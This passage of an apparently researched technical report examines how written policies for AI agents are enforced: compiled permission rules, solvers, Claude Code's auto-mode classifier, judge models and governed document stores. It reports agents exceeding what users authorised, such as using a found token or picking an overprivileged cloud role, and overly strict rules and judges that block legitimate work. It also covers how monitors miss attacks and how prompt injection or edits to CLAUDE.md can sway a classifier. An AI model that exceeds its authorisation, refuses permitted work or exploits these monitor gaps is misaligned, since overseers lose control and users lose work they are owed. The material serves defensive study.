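which means that if *A* is true before the code runs, *B* is true afterward. A verifier tries to prove this. When it fails, it returns a counterexample, and the system revises the code until the proof succeeds. For the shop, *B* might state that the code permits a refund only if the amount is at most $200, a manager has approved or the carrier has reported damage. The proof would rule out every coding mistake that violates this contract. But the contract already contains the decision to rely on the carrier's report, so whoever writes it has to interpret the refund page just as the programmer did. VeriGuard also uses a model at every check to match the agent's data to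 the inputs of the code.

When AWS's AgentCore drafts Cedar rules from a plain description, the automatic checks described earlier can catch a badly broken draft, such as a rule that can never match, but both valid versions of R3 would pass.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) also translates written rules into Cedar but adds a second model as a critic. Cedar's tools check each draft for wrong field names, contradictions and rules that have no effect, while the critic judges whether the draft reflects the original text. The first model revises its draft in response to both.

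Mondl and colleagues tested their translated rules on MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated medical records. They used an 88-rule policy from other researchers, who had encoded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues added some constraints from the other team's software to their translated rules, then replayed recorded runs through them. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94 to 100 percent of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record.

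Mondl and colleagues count this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. It could also mean that the agent would do no useful work for a hospital. The two rules that were triggered most often require the agent to restate who the patient is and to get confirmation before any change. A live agent might have asked for confirmation after a refusal and then continued, as the airline agents did with NOMOS, but a recording can't show that. The test therefore doesn't establish whether the translation is good.

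*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) uses a large language model to fill in a fixed template for each sentence of a written policy, with fields for the actor, action, resource and condition. The software prevents the model from producing output that doesn't fit the template. Ordinary code then converts the completed template into rules for NGAC, a NIST standard that stores permissions as a graph.

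To check the meaning, a program writes each rule as a plain English sentence, and a separate model call judges whether the source sentence states that rule. If the shop used the wrong version of R3, the program would write that support may refund an order when the customer has reported damage. The second step should reject this version because the page requires damage in transit. However, the template has no field for quantities, so it couldn't include the shop's $200 limit.

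Of the translations of 714 sentences from software requirements documents, 95.7 percent were faithful to the original sentence, including some with minor problems such as a slightly too general name, and 77.0 percent were faithful with no such problems. The researchers graded the translations themselves with a language model's help, without seeing which system had produced each one. The check sent 75 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 with errors. Three of the five errors it missed left out a condition, which is a dangerous mistake in a permission.

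Even a correctly translated rule can lose its condition when someone deploys it. The NIST software that enforces these policies can't evaluate conditions, so the standard export granted 98 of 715 permissions unconditionally, although the text had restricted them. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export, which refuses requests for those permissions and leaves the application to check the conditions.

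**Tests from a different model.** Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, had models infer the permission rules of 228 software projects from their code, comments and documentation. After automatic repairs, 99 to 100 percent of the generated rules passed their language's validator. Models from other developers then read the same material and wrote test requests with the answers they expected. The rules agreed with these tests to very different degrees:

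| Language | Agreement with the tests |
|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% |

OpenFGA derives permissions from relationships, such as who owns a document. Most of its tests (82 percent) depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. The difference therefore probably has more to do with how complicated the rules were than with the languages.

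Some disagreements come from incorrect tests, since two human reviewers found 91.5 to 96.9 percent of the sampled tests correct, depending on the language. However, Reparo tends to raise the scores because it rechecks tests that disagree with the rules and leaves most of the others unchanged.

These projects had no single policy document to translate. In an experiment with 12 of the Cedar projects, the model's rules agreed with 57.9 percent of the tests when it had only the documentation, and with 91.9 percent when it also had the code and comments. Much of the difference came from rules missing from the documentation. The shop's manager never wrote down the rule against refunding more than the customer paid, so a translator working from the shop's wiki would have the same difficulty.

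The developers' own rules are not a high standard for comparison, since between 40.6 and 55.7 percent of them failed validation. In one project, however, the only cause was a missing configuration file.

### When a valid rule is the wrong rule

Many possible rules would pass validation, but only a few of them match the page. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's follow-up paper, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), lists ways Rego can compile and still be wrong. A model may drop a qualification such as "for their team", or turn a permission for the assigned nurse into one for every nurse.

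The model may also leave out a prohibition. Suppose the shop's wiki forbids refunds on clearance goods, and the model writes rules that neither permit nor forbid them. These rules work on their own because the engine denies by default. But once the engine also loads R1, which permits any refund up to $200, it will allow clearance refunds up to that amount.

The follow-up compares the staged process with a single prompt that asks the same model for finished Rego. The staged process produced a correct result for 50.3 percent of 372 sentences and the single prompt for 15.3 percent. Most of the gap arose because the single prompt produced no code for 295 sentences. On the 77 sentences that both translated, the staged process was correct for 90.9 percent and the single prompt for 74.0 percent. "Correct" means the code compiled, met a style guide and passed generated tests, so some rules counted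 as correct may still misstate their sentence. Only eight of the 77 sentences were prohibitions. The staged process wrote an active prohibition for seven of them and the single prompt for three.

NOMOS made a subtler mistake with the airline's rule that basic economy flights can't be modified. The compiler attached this rule to the tool that updates flights. But agents also use that tool to upgrade a passenger's cabin, which another clause allows even for basic economy, so the gate wrongly refused these upgrades. Yu and colleagues confirmed that at least four of the 15 refusals they examined were wrong.

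The researchers' hand-written rules for measuring violations contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it. They found it only because they also had another model review refused calls against the full policy and then checked the disputed facts in the transcripts.

### What it would take to prove a translation correct

As with old and new Cedar rules, a solver can settle whether two formal policies are equivalent by searching for a request that only one of them allows. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are true for exactly the requests that each policy allows, the policies are equivalent if and only if neither of these formulas has a solution:

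*P*₁ ∧ ¬*P*₂

¬*P*₁ ∧ *P*₂

In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) tested round-trip translation on 587 policies written in AWS's permission language. Of these, 41 came from user forums and the rest were altered copies. A model explained each policy in plain language, then, in a fresh context, wrote a new policy from the explanation alone. A program checked whether the new policy was equivalent to the original.

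Grok 3 did best at reconstructing policies from written explanations, producing an equivalent policy in 93.7 percent of cases. Most reasoning models scored at least 86.4 percent, but a Claude model scored only 36.0 percent. Models without extended reasoning scored between 15.4 and 45.8 percent. These models are well behind current ones. The scores also don't isolate the step from prose to code, because some failures may have come from explanations that left something out. The test does show that a good explanation is weak evidence that a policy behaves as intended. When the reasoning models explained their reconstructed policies, an automatic measure rated the new explanations 90.7 to 96.0 percent similar to the original ones, even where many of the policies behaved differently.

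The round trip is possible because it begins and ends with a formal policy. The refund page has no formula to put in place of *P*₁. To prove that the compiled rules match the page, somebody would first have to write the specified policy *s*, the function that the page describes, as a formula, and that translation could also be wrong. Even rules that matched *s* perfectly would leave the policy gap, the cases where the page differs from what the manager wants.

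Vatsa and colleagues describe a paradox in using a language model to translate written rules into code. If a specification is complete and unambiguous, existing tools can compile it without a language model, but if it is ambiguous, there is nothing to verify the model's reading against. The first claim is too strong, because a rule can be clear to people but written in English, which ordinary compilers can't read. The second claim is true of proof, but it is still possible to ask the person who wrote the rule what they meant.

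The shop could take a random sample of past refund requests, have the manager decide each one, and compare the answers with the policy engine's. If they agree on all *n* requests, the shop can be 95 percent confident that the engine errs on fewer than about

3 / *n*

of such requests. With 300 requests, that is 1 percent. The guarantee covers only requests like those in the sample. If one request in 5,000 concerns a recalled heater, the sample will probably contain none, and the manager will learn nothing about that rule.

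The shop could also have two different models translate the page, then use a solver to find a request on which the translations disagree. If one model reads the transit exception as removing the need for approval and the other reads it as removing only the $200 limit, the solver would return something like a $350 lamp that broke in the van. The manager can decide how to handle that request without reading any code. The basic economy case is a reminder that this method misses any misreading the two models share.

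### Who should review the translation

One person rarely has both kinds of knowledge the review requires. The support manager knows what the shop wants but may not be able to read Cedar. A programmer knows what each field records and which actions each tool can perform, but may not know whether the shop means to trust the customer's box. In the airline example, the reviewer would also have had to know that the tool for changing flights changes cabins too.

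The programmer should check the fields and tools, and the manager should decide concrete cases. The manager also needs to see the sentences that produced no rule, since a list of finished rules won't show what is missing. NOMOS extracted rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Some of the other four may contain nothing that a gate could enforce, but a person has to confirm that.

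Somebody should also review the conditions that people prepared in advance. One condition for the AgentDojo policies is supposed to check that the user asked for an action. For anything other than a payment, the code mostly looks for verbs such as "update" in the user's messages, so a rule can use the right condition and still allow a change that the user never wanted.

Checking everything by hand takes a lot of work, so a good automatic check should pick out the likely mistakes. With the translation back into English, a person would review about 105 of every 1,000 sentences. If the reviewer corrected every error among them, the number of wrong translations would fall from 43 to about 7.

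Reading the formal rules is an unreliable way to find the rest. PolicySummarizer, a tool by Vatsa and colleagues, calculates which requests a policy allows and describes them in a short pattern. In one example, a musician who wants to publish some songs and lyrics has a policy that allows everything and then denies everything outside two folders. The tool reduces this to the two groups of files people can open. In a user study, it raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task from 39 to 93 percent. It can also describe how two versions of a policy differ.

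Running a rule is a more reliable way to find out what it will do than asking a model. In the same research, reasoning models predicted whether a policy would allow a request and were right 59.1 to 67.9 percent of the time. Half the requests were allowed and half were denied, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. Today's models would probably do better, but the policy engine gives the exact answer in a fraction of a second.

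### When somebody edits the page afterward

Suppose the manager raises the limit on the wiki from $200 to $250. The agent reads the new page and promises a customer $230, but the gate blocks the refund because R1 still contains 200. The customer complains, and the shop soon finds the cause. Now suppose the manager instead lowers the limit to $100 after a wave of fraud. The gate will still allow a $180 refund whenever the agent fails to follow the new page, and no customer complaint will alert the shop.

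Code can also stop matching the written rules. After complaints, a programmer might change R3 to accept photographs of the damage without updating the wiki. New employees would then learn a rule that the shop no longer applies.

To detect such differences, the shop needs to link each rule to the sentence it came from. NOMOS stores the original sentence with every rule, and Habib and colleagues store an identifier for it. The shop could also save a digital fingerprint of the page when it compiles the rules, and alert the manager if the page no longer matches it. This wouldn't catch an edit to another page that changes what "transit" means, unless the shop tracked that page too.

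Retranslating the whole page after each edit creates a different risk, because the model may change rules whose sentences nobody edited. Yu and colleagues compiled their travel policy twice with the same model. One version checked that the user had named the details of a calendar event, while the other checked only that the user had asked for some change, and so allowed an attacker's event. The fixed template seems more consistent. In three identical runs by Habib and colleagues, the number of exact matches among 234 sentences varied by at most two. They leave updates to single sentences for future work.

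A solver can show whether a new translation changed more than the manager intended. After the edit to $250, the old and new rules should differ only on refunds of more than $200 and at most $250 that have no approval or carrier report. If the solver finds any other difference, someone should look at it before the new rules take effect.

The shop also has to decide how quickly an edit should reach the gate. If software translates and deploys every change automatically, anyone who can edit the refund page can change payments again, and the policy engine only delays the effect by a few minutes. If a person has to approve every change, the old limit stays in force until they do, which is a problem when the manager has just lowered it to stop fraud. One compromise is to deploy a change immediately if the solver confirms that the new rules allow nothing the old ones denied, and to hold every other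 change for approval. A malicious editor could still block honest customers' refunds, but would need approval to raise the limit and pay a friend.

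## Can a model judge written rules behind a hard-coded gate?

Some rules are too vague to translate into code, such as the shop's rule that support may offer reasonable compensation for a late delivery. Another kind of hybrid leaves such rules in prose. Fixed rules settle the clear cases at the gate, and a model separate from the agent reads the written rules and judges the rest. The best-documented example is auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did when they had to approve each one. When outside researchers tested it on harder cases, it missed many of them.

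### A second opinion on the lamp

Suppose the shop drops R3, which relied on the carrier's report, but keeps its Cedar rules for small refunds (R1) and approved refunds (R2) and its ban on refunding more than the price (R4). When no rule matches a request, the gate passes it to a judge, a model that reads the refund page and the facts of the case. The judge decides whether the $350 lamp counts as damaged in transit.

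As before, *F* is the set of prohibitions that match a request and *P* the set of permissions. If *J* is the judge's answer, the gate applies this test:

allow ⇔ *F* = ∅ and (*P* ≠ ∅ or *J* = yes)

The judge can turn a refusal into a payment, but it can't overrule R4, which is a fixed rule. A single refund therefore can't exceed the price of the order, even if the judge misreads the page or a customer deceives it.

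### What Claude Code checks before it consults a model

Claude Code has three kinds of fixed rules. Deny rules block a tool call, ask rules require the user's approval, and allow rules let the call run without it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software checks them in that order and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if a company denies every command for Amazon's cloud, a developer can't use an allow rule to permit the one that lists files.

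Rules for shell commands match the command's text, so they can miss the same command written differently. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however a command is written. A sandbox restricts the files and network connections a program can reach.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model that Anthropic calls a classifier gives most of the approvals that the user would otherwise give. Deny rules and explicit ask rules still come first, and the classifier can't override them. Narrow allow rules, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests, still apply. Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let the agent run any code, because under those rules the riskiest commands would never reach the classifier.

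Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing files inside the project also skip the classifier, since developers can review those edits later. The classifier mostly judges shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar arrangement. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the agent works inside a sandbox and a separate agent reviews only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

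### Four tiers of written rules

The classifier's rules are ordinary sentences in three lists. The user's own request forms a fourth tier. Anthropic's configuration guide gives this order:

| Tier | Effect | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Blocks the action, for example sending private data to an outside service | Nothing |
| Soft deny | Blocks destructive actions, such as a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history | An allow rule or an explicit request |
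| Allow | Makes exceptions to soft denials | A hard denial |
| Explicit user intent | Lifts any remaining soft denial if the user asked for exactly this action | A hard denial |

Let *H*, *S* and *A* be the hard denials, soft denials and exceptions that match an action, and let *u* be true if the user explicitly asked for it. Then

block ⇔ *H* ≠ ∅ or (*S* ≠ ∅ and *A* = ∅ and not *u*)

A general request doesn't count as explicit. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

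An action goes ahead if neither deny list covers it, which is the reverse of default deny. The lists therefore have to be broad. When Anthropic first described the system, it had more than twenty built-in rules blocking actions such as destroying data, weakening security and skipping review.

A policy engine would calculate this formula exactly, but here a model has to follow it. Even a hard denial works only if the model recognizes that the action falls under it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule, which blocks them before they reach the classifier.

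The shop couldn't copy the fourth tier. Claude Code's user is usually a developer with the right to decide what happens to the project, so an explicit request is good evidence of permission. The shop's agent talks to customers, and a customer who writes "refund my $350 lamp" has explicitly requested a refund but has no right to approve it. The shop would have to count only a manager's request as permission.

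### Where the classifier gets its rules

The classifier accepts rules from a developer's personal settings and from managed settings, which an organization's administrators control. It ignores rules in the two settings files in the project folder. Otherwise, a downloaded project could include allow rules written by a stranger, or a program that runs during the build could add them.

The classifier nevertheless reads CLAUDE.md, which usually sits in the same folder. Anthropic has it read the file so that an instruction such as "never force push" influences both the agent and the classifier. Prose can also express rules that fixed settings can't. Yan's example is a ban on committing secrets, which is one of the classifier's built-in rules.

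Because the classifier reads CLAUDE.md, anyone who can edit the file has, in effect, some authority over the classifier. At worst, an unwanted prohibition stops the agent from doing legitimate work. A sentence that sounds like a permission is more dangerous, and its effect depends on how much weight a model gives it.

Claude Code combines the lists from all accepted sources, so a developer can't delete an organization's entries but can add personal ones that override some of them. If a company adds a soft denial against changing its production database and a developer adds an allow entry for database updates, the allow entry takes precedence, because allow entries override soft denials regardless of who wrote them. Anthropic describes the combination as "not a hard policy boundary". The developer's entry couldn't override a hard denial or a managed deny rule.

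### Anthropic's own error rates

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates for the first version:

| Test set | Size | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from Anthropic employees' real work | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
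| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, as the PocketOS agent did when it used a token it had found. The second stage removes nearly all the wrong blocks but more than doubles the number of overeager actions that get through. Because there were only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

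In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might treat a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A wrong block does much less harm, because the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

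Whether a 17 percent miss rate is acceptable depends on how well people do the same job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users reject 3 percent of permission prompts, compared with 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so the low rejection rate for prompts doesn't prove that users are careless.

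An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, though, so they had less to lose than real users.

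Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode was still optional at the time, so people who used it may have been doing different work.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which makes the product. The company set auto mode as the default on three of its plans on August 14, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

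### Tests by other organizations

Anthropic paid for two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the same attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so this test provides little evidence about the classifier's effectiveness.

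Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher's attacks on auto mode succeeded in three or four out of five runs. Those samples are tiny, and the attacks were designed to succeed, but the results show that zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't rule out successful attacks.

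In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out what they call the first independent evaluation of auto mode, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target, extent or risk of the action vague. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions it should have blocked, partly because 36.8 percent of all actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

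These rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because Ji and colleagues chose only difficult cases, while most real tool calls are routine. The classifier has also changed since April. But ambiguous cases are the main reason to have a judge, so this result matters more to the shop than the 0.4 percent.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared auto mode with several other ways of approving commands. On 682 coding tasks, 14.8 percent of runs in auto mode ended in harm, compared with 19.7 percent of runs with no approval. On a second set of tasks, where an innocent-looking command ran harmful code, the rates were 62.7 and 71.6 percent. The tests used an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier model and a Chinese model as the agent, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product.

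Their system, Caper, gives the same judging model more evidence. It first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the judge what changed. If the judge rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier, the harmful share fell from 14.8 to 10.0 percent on the first set and from 62.7 to 6.9 percent on the second.

The errors on the second set therefore came from missing information, and a stricter judge wouldn't have fixed them. Caper's judge blocked 61.8 percent of harmless commands that looked the same as harmful ones when it didn't have the report on what changed, and 1.0 percent when it did. The shop's judge has a similar problem if it reads only the refund page and the complaint, because neither shows whether the lamp broke in the van.

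### How much of the conversation should a judge read?

The auto mode classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the tool results because they may contain prompt injections. Adding both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

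In customer service, a judge needs to see more of the conversation. It needs the booking record to check whether a customer may change a flight, and the messages to check whether the customer agreed to the price. *PolicyGuard* (2026) therefore has a verifier that reads the whole dialogue. Before the agent uses a tool to change something, the verifier compares the dialogue with the policy text and a checklist for that tool. If a step is missing, it tells the agent which one.

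The same team's next system, PolicyGuide, checks the procedure throughout the conversation. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) describe how a model first turns the written policy into a workflow graph, a map of the required steps and the branches between them. After each customer message, a verifier works out which steps are complete and tells the agent what to do next. It accepts facts about eligibility only if a tool's result confirms them, but it takes the customer's choices and consent from the customer's messages. The shop could likewise let a customer's message settle the choice between a refund and a replacement, but require a tool's result to confirm that a manager approved the refund.

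Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on τ²-bench, the customer service test that also served for NOMOS. GPT-5.4 was both agent and verifier. These are the shares of tasks that the agent completed on all four attempts:

| | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Mean Pass^4 rose from 0.42 without a verifier to 0.62 with PolicyGuide, but most of the improvement came from telecom. Fixing a phone problem involves diagnosing it, giving instructions and checking the result, and many of these steps change nothing in the company's systems. A verifier triggered only by changes therefore intervenes too late or not at all. In retail, the differences could be due to chance. The shop's refund rule involves few steps in a fixed order, so the shop would probably gain less than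 a telecom company.

When the agent had the workflow graph in its own context but no separate verifier, its Pass^4 on 40 retail tasks fell from 57.5 to 35.0 percent. In tests where simulated customers lied about their eligibility, they got a forbidden change in 8.7 percent of attempts with PolicyGuide, compared with 20.0 percent without a verifier.

However, PolicyGuide stops only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, then relies on the agent to follow its advice. If the verifier fails, the agent continues without it. Because PolicyGuide is not a gate, the shop would still need to enforce R4 in code.

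### Formal rules that put a question to a model

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gives the model a smaller role. Before the agent starts each task, a model writes a formal policy that specifies which tool calls may happen, in what order and with what arguments. That model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so text that the agent reads later normally can't affect the policy.

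Some conditions need judgment, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. For these, the policy can put a yes-or-no question to a model, which sees only the texts it needs to compare. A policy for the lamp might look like this:

```
read_order@order .
issue_refund(order_id = PREDICATE(same_order),
             amount   = PREDICATE(within_price),
             reason   = PREDICATE(transit_damage))
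```

The agent must read an order before it can issue a refund. Ordinary code checks that the refund is for that order and doesn't exceed its price. The last condition asks a model whether the stated reason describes damage in transit. If *C* is true when every coded condition holds, then

allow ⇔ *C* and *J* = yes

Here the judge can only refuse. Even if someone deceives it, the coded conditions still apply. (The shop would have to derive the policy from its refund page, since the request comes from a customer.)

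Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker completely controlled the agent and that every judge answered yes, then checking whether the policy still permitted any route to the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks, depending on the model that wrote them. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83 to 87 percent. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and attacks that misuse tools the task needs, Sapien ruled out 64.6 percent and the list 32.4 percent.

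More than 80 percent of the successful attacks on each test exploited something that only judgment could detect, such as false content in a file the agent was allowed to write. Assuming that every judge fails makes these figures a lower limit for the policies tested, but it also means they don't measure how much the judges help.

With Sapien, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy. Some failures came from judges that interpreted a request more literally than a person would. In one, the user asked to update a "standing order" for rent, and the judge refused because the bank had recorded it as a one-time payment.

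### Models trained to apply any written policy

An organization can use an existing model as its judge. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that label text according to a policy the developer supplies (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025). Developers can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the models when the subject is nuanced, when there are too few examples to train an ordinary classifier, and when quality matters more than speed. According to TechInformed, OpenAI also warned that classifiers trained on many labeled examples can do better on some complex risks.

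These models label text, which is a different task from approving actions. When Wu and colleagues used the smaller one to approve commands, 18.6 percent of the runs on their first set of tasks still ended in harm, only slightly fewer than with no approval. On the second set, the model blocked 15.7 percent of the harmless commands.

Newer models judge agents' behavior directly. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a list of rules and a record of what an agent did, and identifies which rules the agent broke. It treats the rules as trusted and the record as untrusted. Its accuracy at detecting violations was 89.3 percent on one test and 71.8 percent on another, so accuracy on one set of policies is a poor guide to how well such a model would apply the shop's policies.

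Like an agent, a judge with a long rulebook has to find the relevant rule. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a model to select from a library of 30 policies before judging. Its developers advise against relying on it alone for enforcement where the stakes are high. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) presents IBM's CUGA, which stores policies as text files with triggers. Software first looks for keywords that should block a request. If several policies match by meaning, a model chooses between them. CUGA also inspects the code the agent has written and can wait for a person's approval before a risky tool runs. These checks help when unusual wording gets past the keywords.

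With CUGA's policies, the open model GPT-OSS-120B completed 82.3 percent of 26 business tasks, up from 49.2 percent. But many of the policies explain how to do the work, for example by identifying unreliable data sources, so the increase doesn't measure how well CUGA enforces permissions.

### When is judgment worth the cost?

A judge is most useful for cases that nobody foresaw, such as the parcel in the flooded depot. It can also refuse an action that every fixed rule permits. In an example from Anthropic's own work, someone asked Claude to set up access for reading billing records, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier detected that the role gave far more access than requested.

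One drawback of using a model is delay. Sapien's coded checks took less than a millisecond per step, but its model queries added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to an AgentDojo task. Writing the policy took much longer, an average of 148 seconds per task on Toolathlon. Caper's judge took 3.2 seconds for a typical command. A customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice that delay, but it would add 16 minutes to the work of a coding agent that runs 300 commands. This is why Claude Code lets routine actions skip the classifier.

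PolicyGuide's verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation, which is easier to justify where mistakes are expensive. It pays for itself if it prevents one wrongful $350 refund in every 875 conversations, but it would be a poor purchase for a shop that sells $5 items.

Inconsistency is harder to remove because the judge is also a language model. Fixed rules can reduce the number of cases the judge decides. If they correctly settle 90 percent of refunds and the judge gets 10 percent of the rest wrong, the shop gets 1 percent of all refunds wrong. Those errors would still be in the unusual cases, where customers may have no other remedy.

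Two models also don't necessarily provide two independent checks. Suppose the agent attempts a wrongful refund in 5 percent of cases and the judge misses 17 percent of those. If the errors are independent, the shop pays a wrongful refund in

0.05 × 0.17 ≈ 0.9 percent

of cases. But if both models read "damaged in transit" too generously, the judge will approve most of the agent's mistakes. Hiding the agent's explanations from the judge prevents one cause of shared errors, but both models still read the same ambiguous page.

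The shop could therefore let the judge approve refunds only up to a fixed limit, such as $500, and send larger ones to the manager. It could also record each case and the judge's reasons. If the same question about parcels left in the rain keeps coming up, the manager can answer it once and have a programmer add the answer to the fixed rules.

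## How can the document store be made safe to take rules from?

A judge behind a hard-coded gate still reads the refund page, so anyone who can change the page can change the judge's verdicts. A third hybrid leaves the rules in prose but manages the document store the way programmers manage code, with named owners, reviews and a version history. Far fewer people can then change what the agent does. Some bad rules will still get in, so the shop also needs a limit set in code that no document can raise.

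### Seven measures for the refund page

All 400 employees can edit pages that the agent searches, so the shop can start by moving its binding rules into a separate collection. If the agent also searches the rest of the wiki for product facts, a sentence about refunds there can still influence it. The separation is complete only when the model that decides refunds sees no other wiki pages.

| Measure | What it stops | What still gets through |
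|---|---|---|
| Separate collection for binding rules | A warehouse worker's page that allows $2,000 refunds | A wrong rule inside the collection |
| Few editors | Edits by the other 396 employees | An official editor's mistake, or a stolen account |
| A second person's approval | One editor's typo or fraud | A mistake that both people miss |
| Signed versions | Changes made directly in storage, without review | A bad rule that the reviewer signed |
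| Effective dates | A December offer that the agent applies in October | A wrong date |
| Retrieval of approved versions only | Drafts, training exercises and superseded pages | An approved page that nobody has updated |
| A log of the exact rule text | Nothing at the time | Everything, but the shop can trace it later |

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a document store with most of these measures. In its governed mode, every new page starts as a draft, searches exclude drafts, and only a reviewer who didn't write a version can publish it. If a team lead changes the refund limit from $200 to $2,000, the agent keeps using $200 until another reviewer approves the change. The store can also keep material from outside services, such as a supplier's return terms, out of later sessions' searches until a person promotes it. The shop should require the same approval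 for removing a page, because archiving the page that prohibits refunds on clearance goods would allow those refunds.

ContextNest makes secret changes to a page's history detectable with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. The hash for version *n* also covers the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, text of version *n*, *n*, editor, time)

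If someone later changes the limit in version 12, or the name of its editor, the hashes from version 12 onward no longer match. A person who can write directly to the storage could recalculate them all, so Sulpovar and colleagues present the hashes as evidence of tampering, not protection against it. Signatures can provide some protection. If the reviewer signs each version with a private key, the search software can reject any version without a valid signature, which an intruder can't produce without the key.

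There is little evidence on how much it helps to search only approved versions. Sulpovar and colleagues added outdated copies of six documents to a small collection and asked 30 questions whose answers had changed. The model answered 93 percent correctly with ordinary keyword search over all versions and 90 percent with the same search over current versions only. It reached 97 percent with ContextNest's method, which selects documents by their labels. Each score differs from the next by only one question. Still, in one failure, the model found an archived page and confidently described an error format that a newer standard had replaced.

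A log can show which refunds to correct, though it can't prevent wrong ones. For each page an agent reads, ContextNest records the version, its author and the time. If the manager discovers that version 12 of the refund page had the wrong limit, the shop can list every payment the agent made after reading that version. Repeating the agent's search later is a less reliable way to find out what it read. When Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each through a common kind of search by meaning, the results varied for 40 of them. They had rebuilt the search index in a different order between some runs, so results would vary less in a system with a stable index.

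The record should cover people's approvals too. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes tying each approval to the evidence the person reviewed and the version of the policy. GitHub's branch protection, which many teams use to require code review, ties an approval only to the proposed change. If a manager approves the lamp refund after seeing a photograph and the customer then sends a different one, the shop would want the manager to look again.

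### A ceiling that no document can raise

Reviews control who can introduce a rule, while a ceiling limits the damage from any rule, whoever wrote it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, develop the idea for agents that change while they work, for example by saving notes or adding tools. When users grant an agent authority, they fix a set *B* of permitted effects. The agent's active authority can shrink freely within *B* and grow again under set conditions, but only a new grant from the user can replace *B*. The same principle works for documents. If *D* is the set of actions that the documents permit, then

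allowed = *D* ∩ *B*

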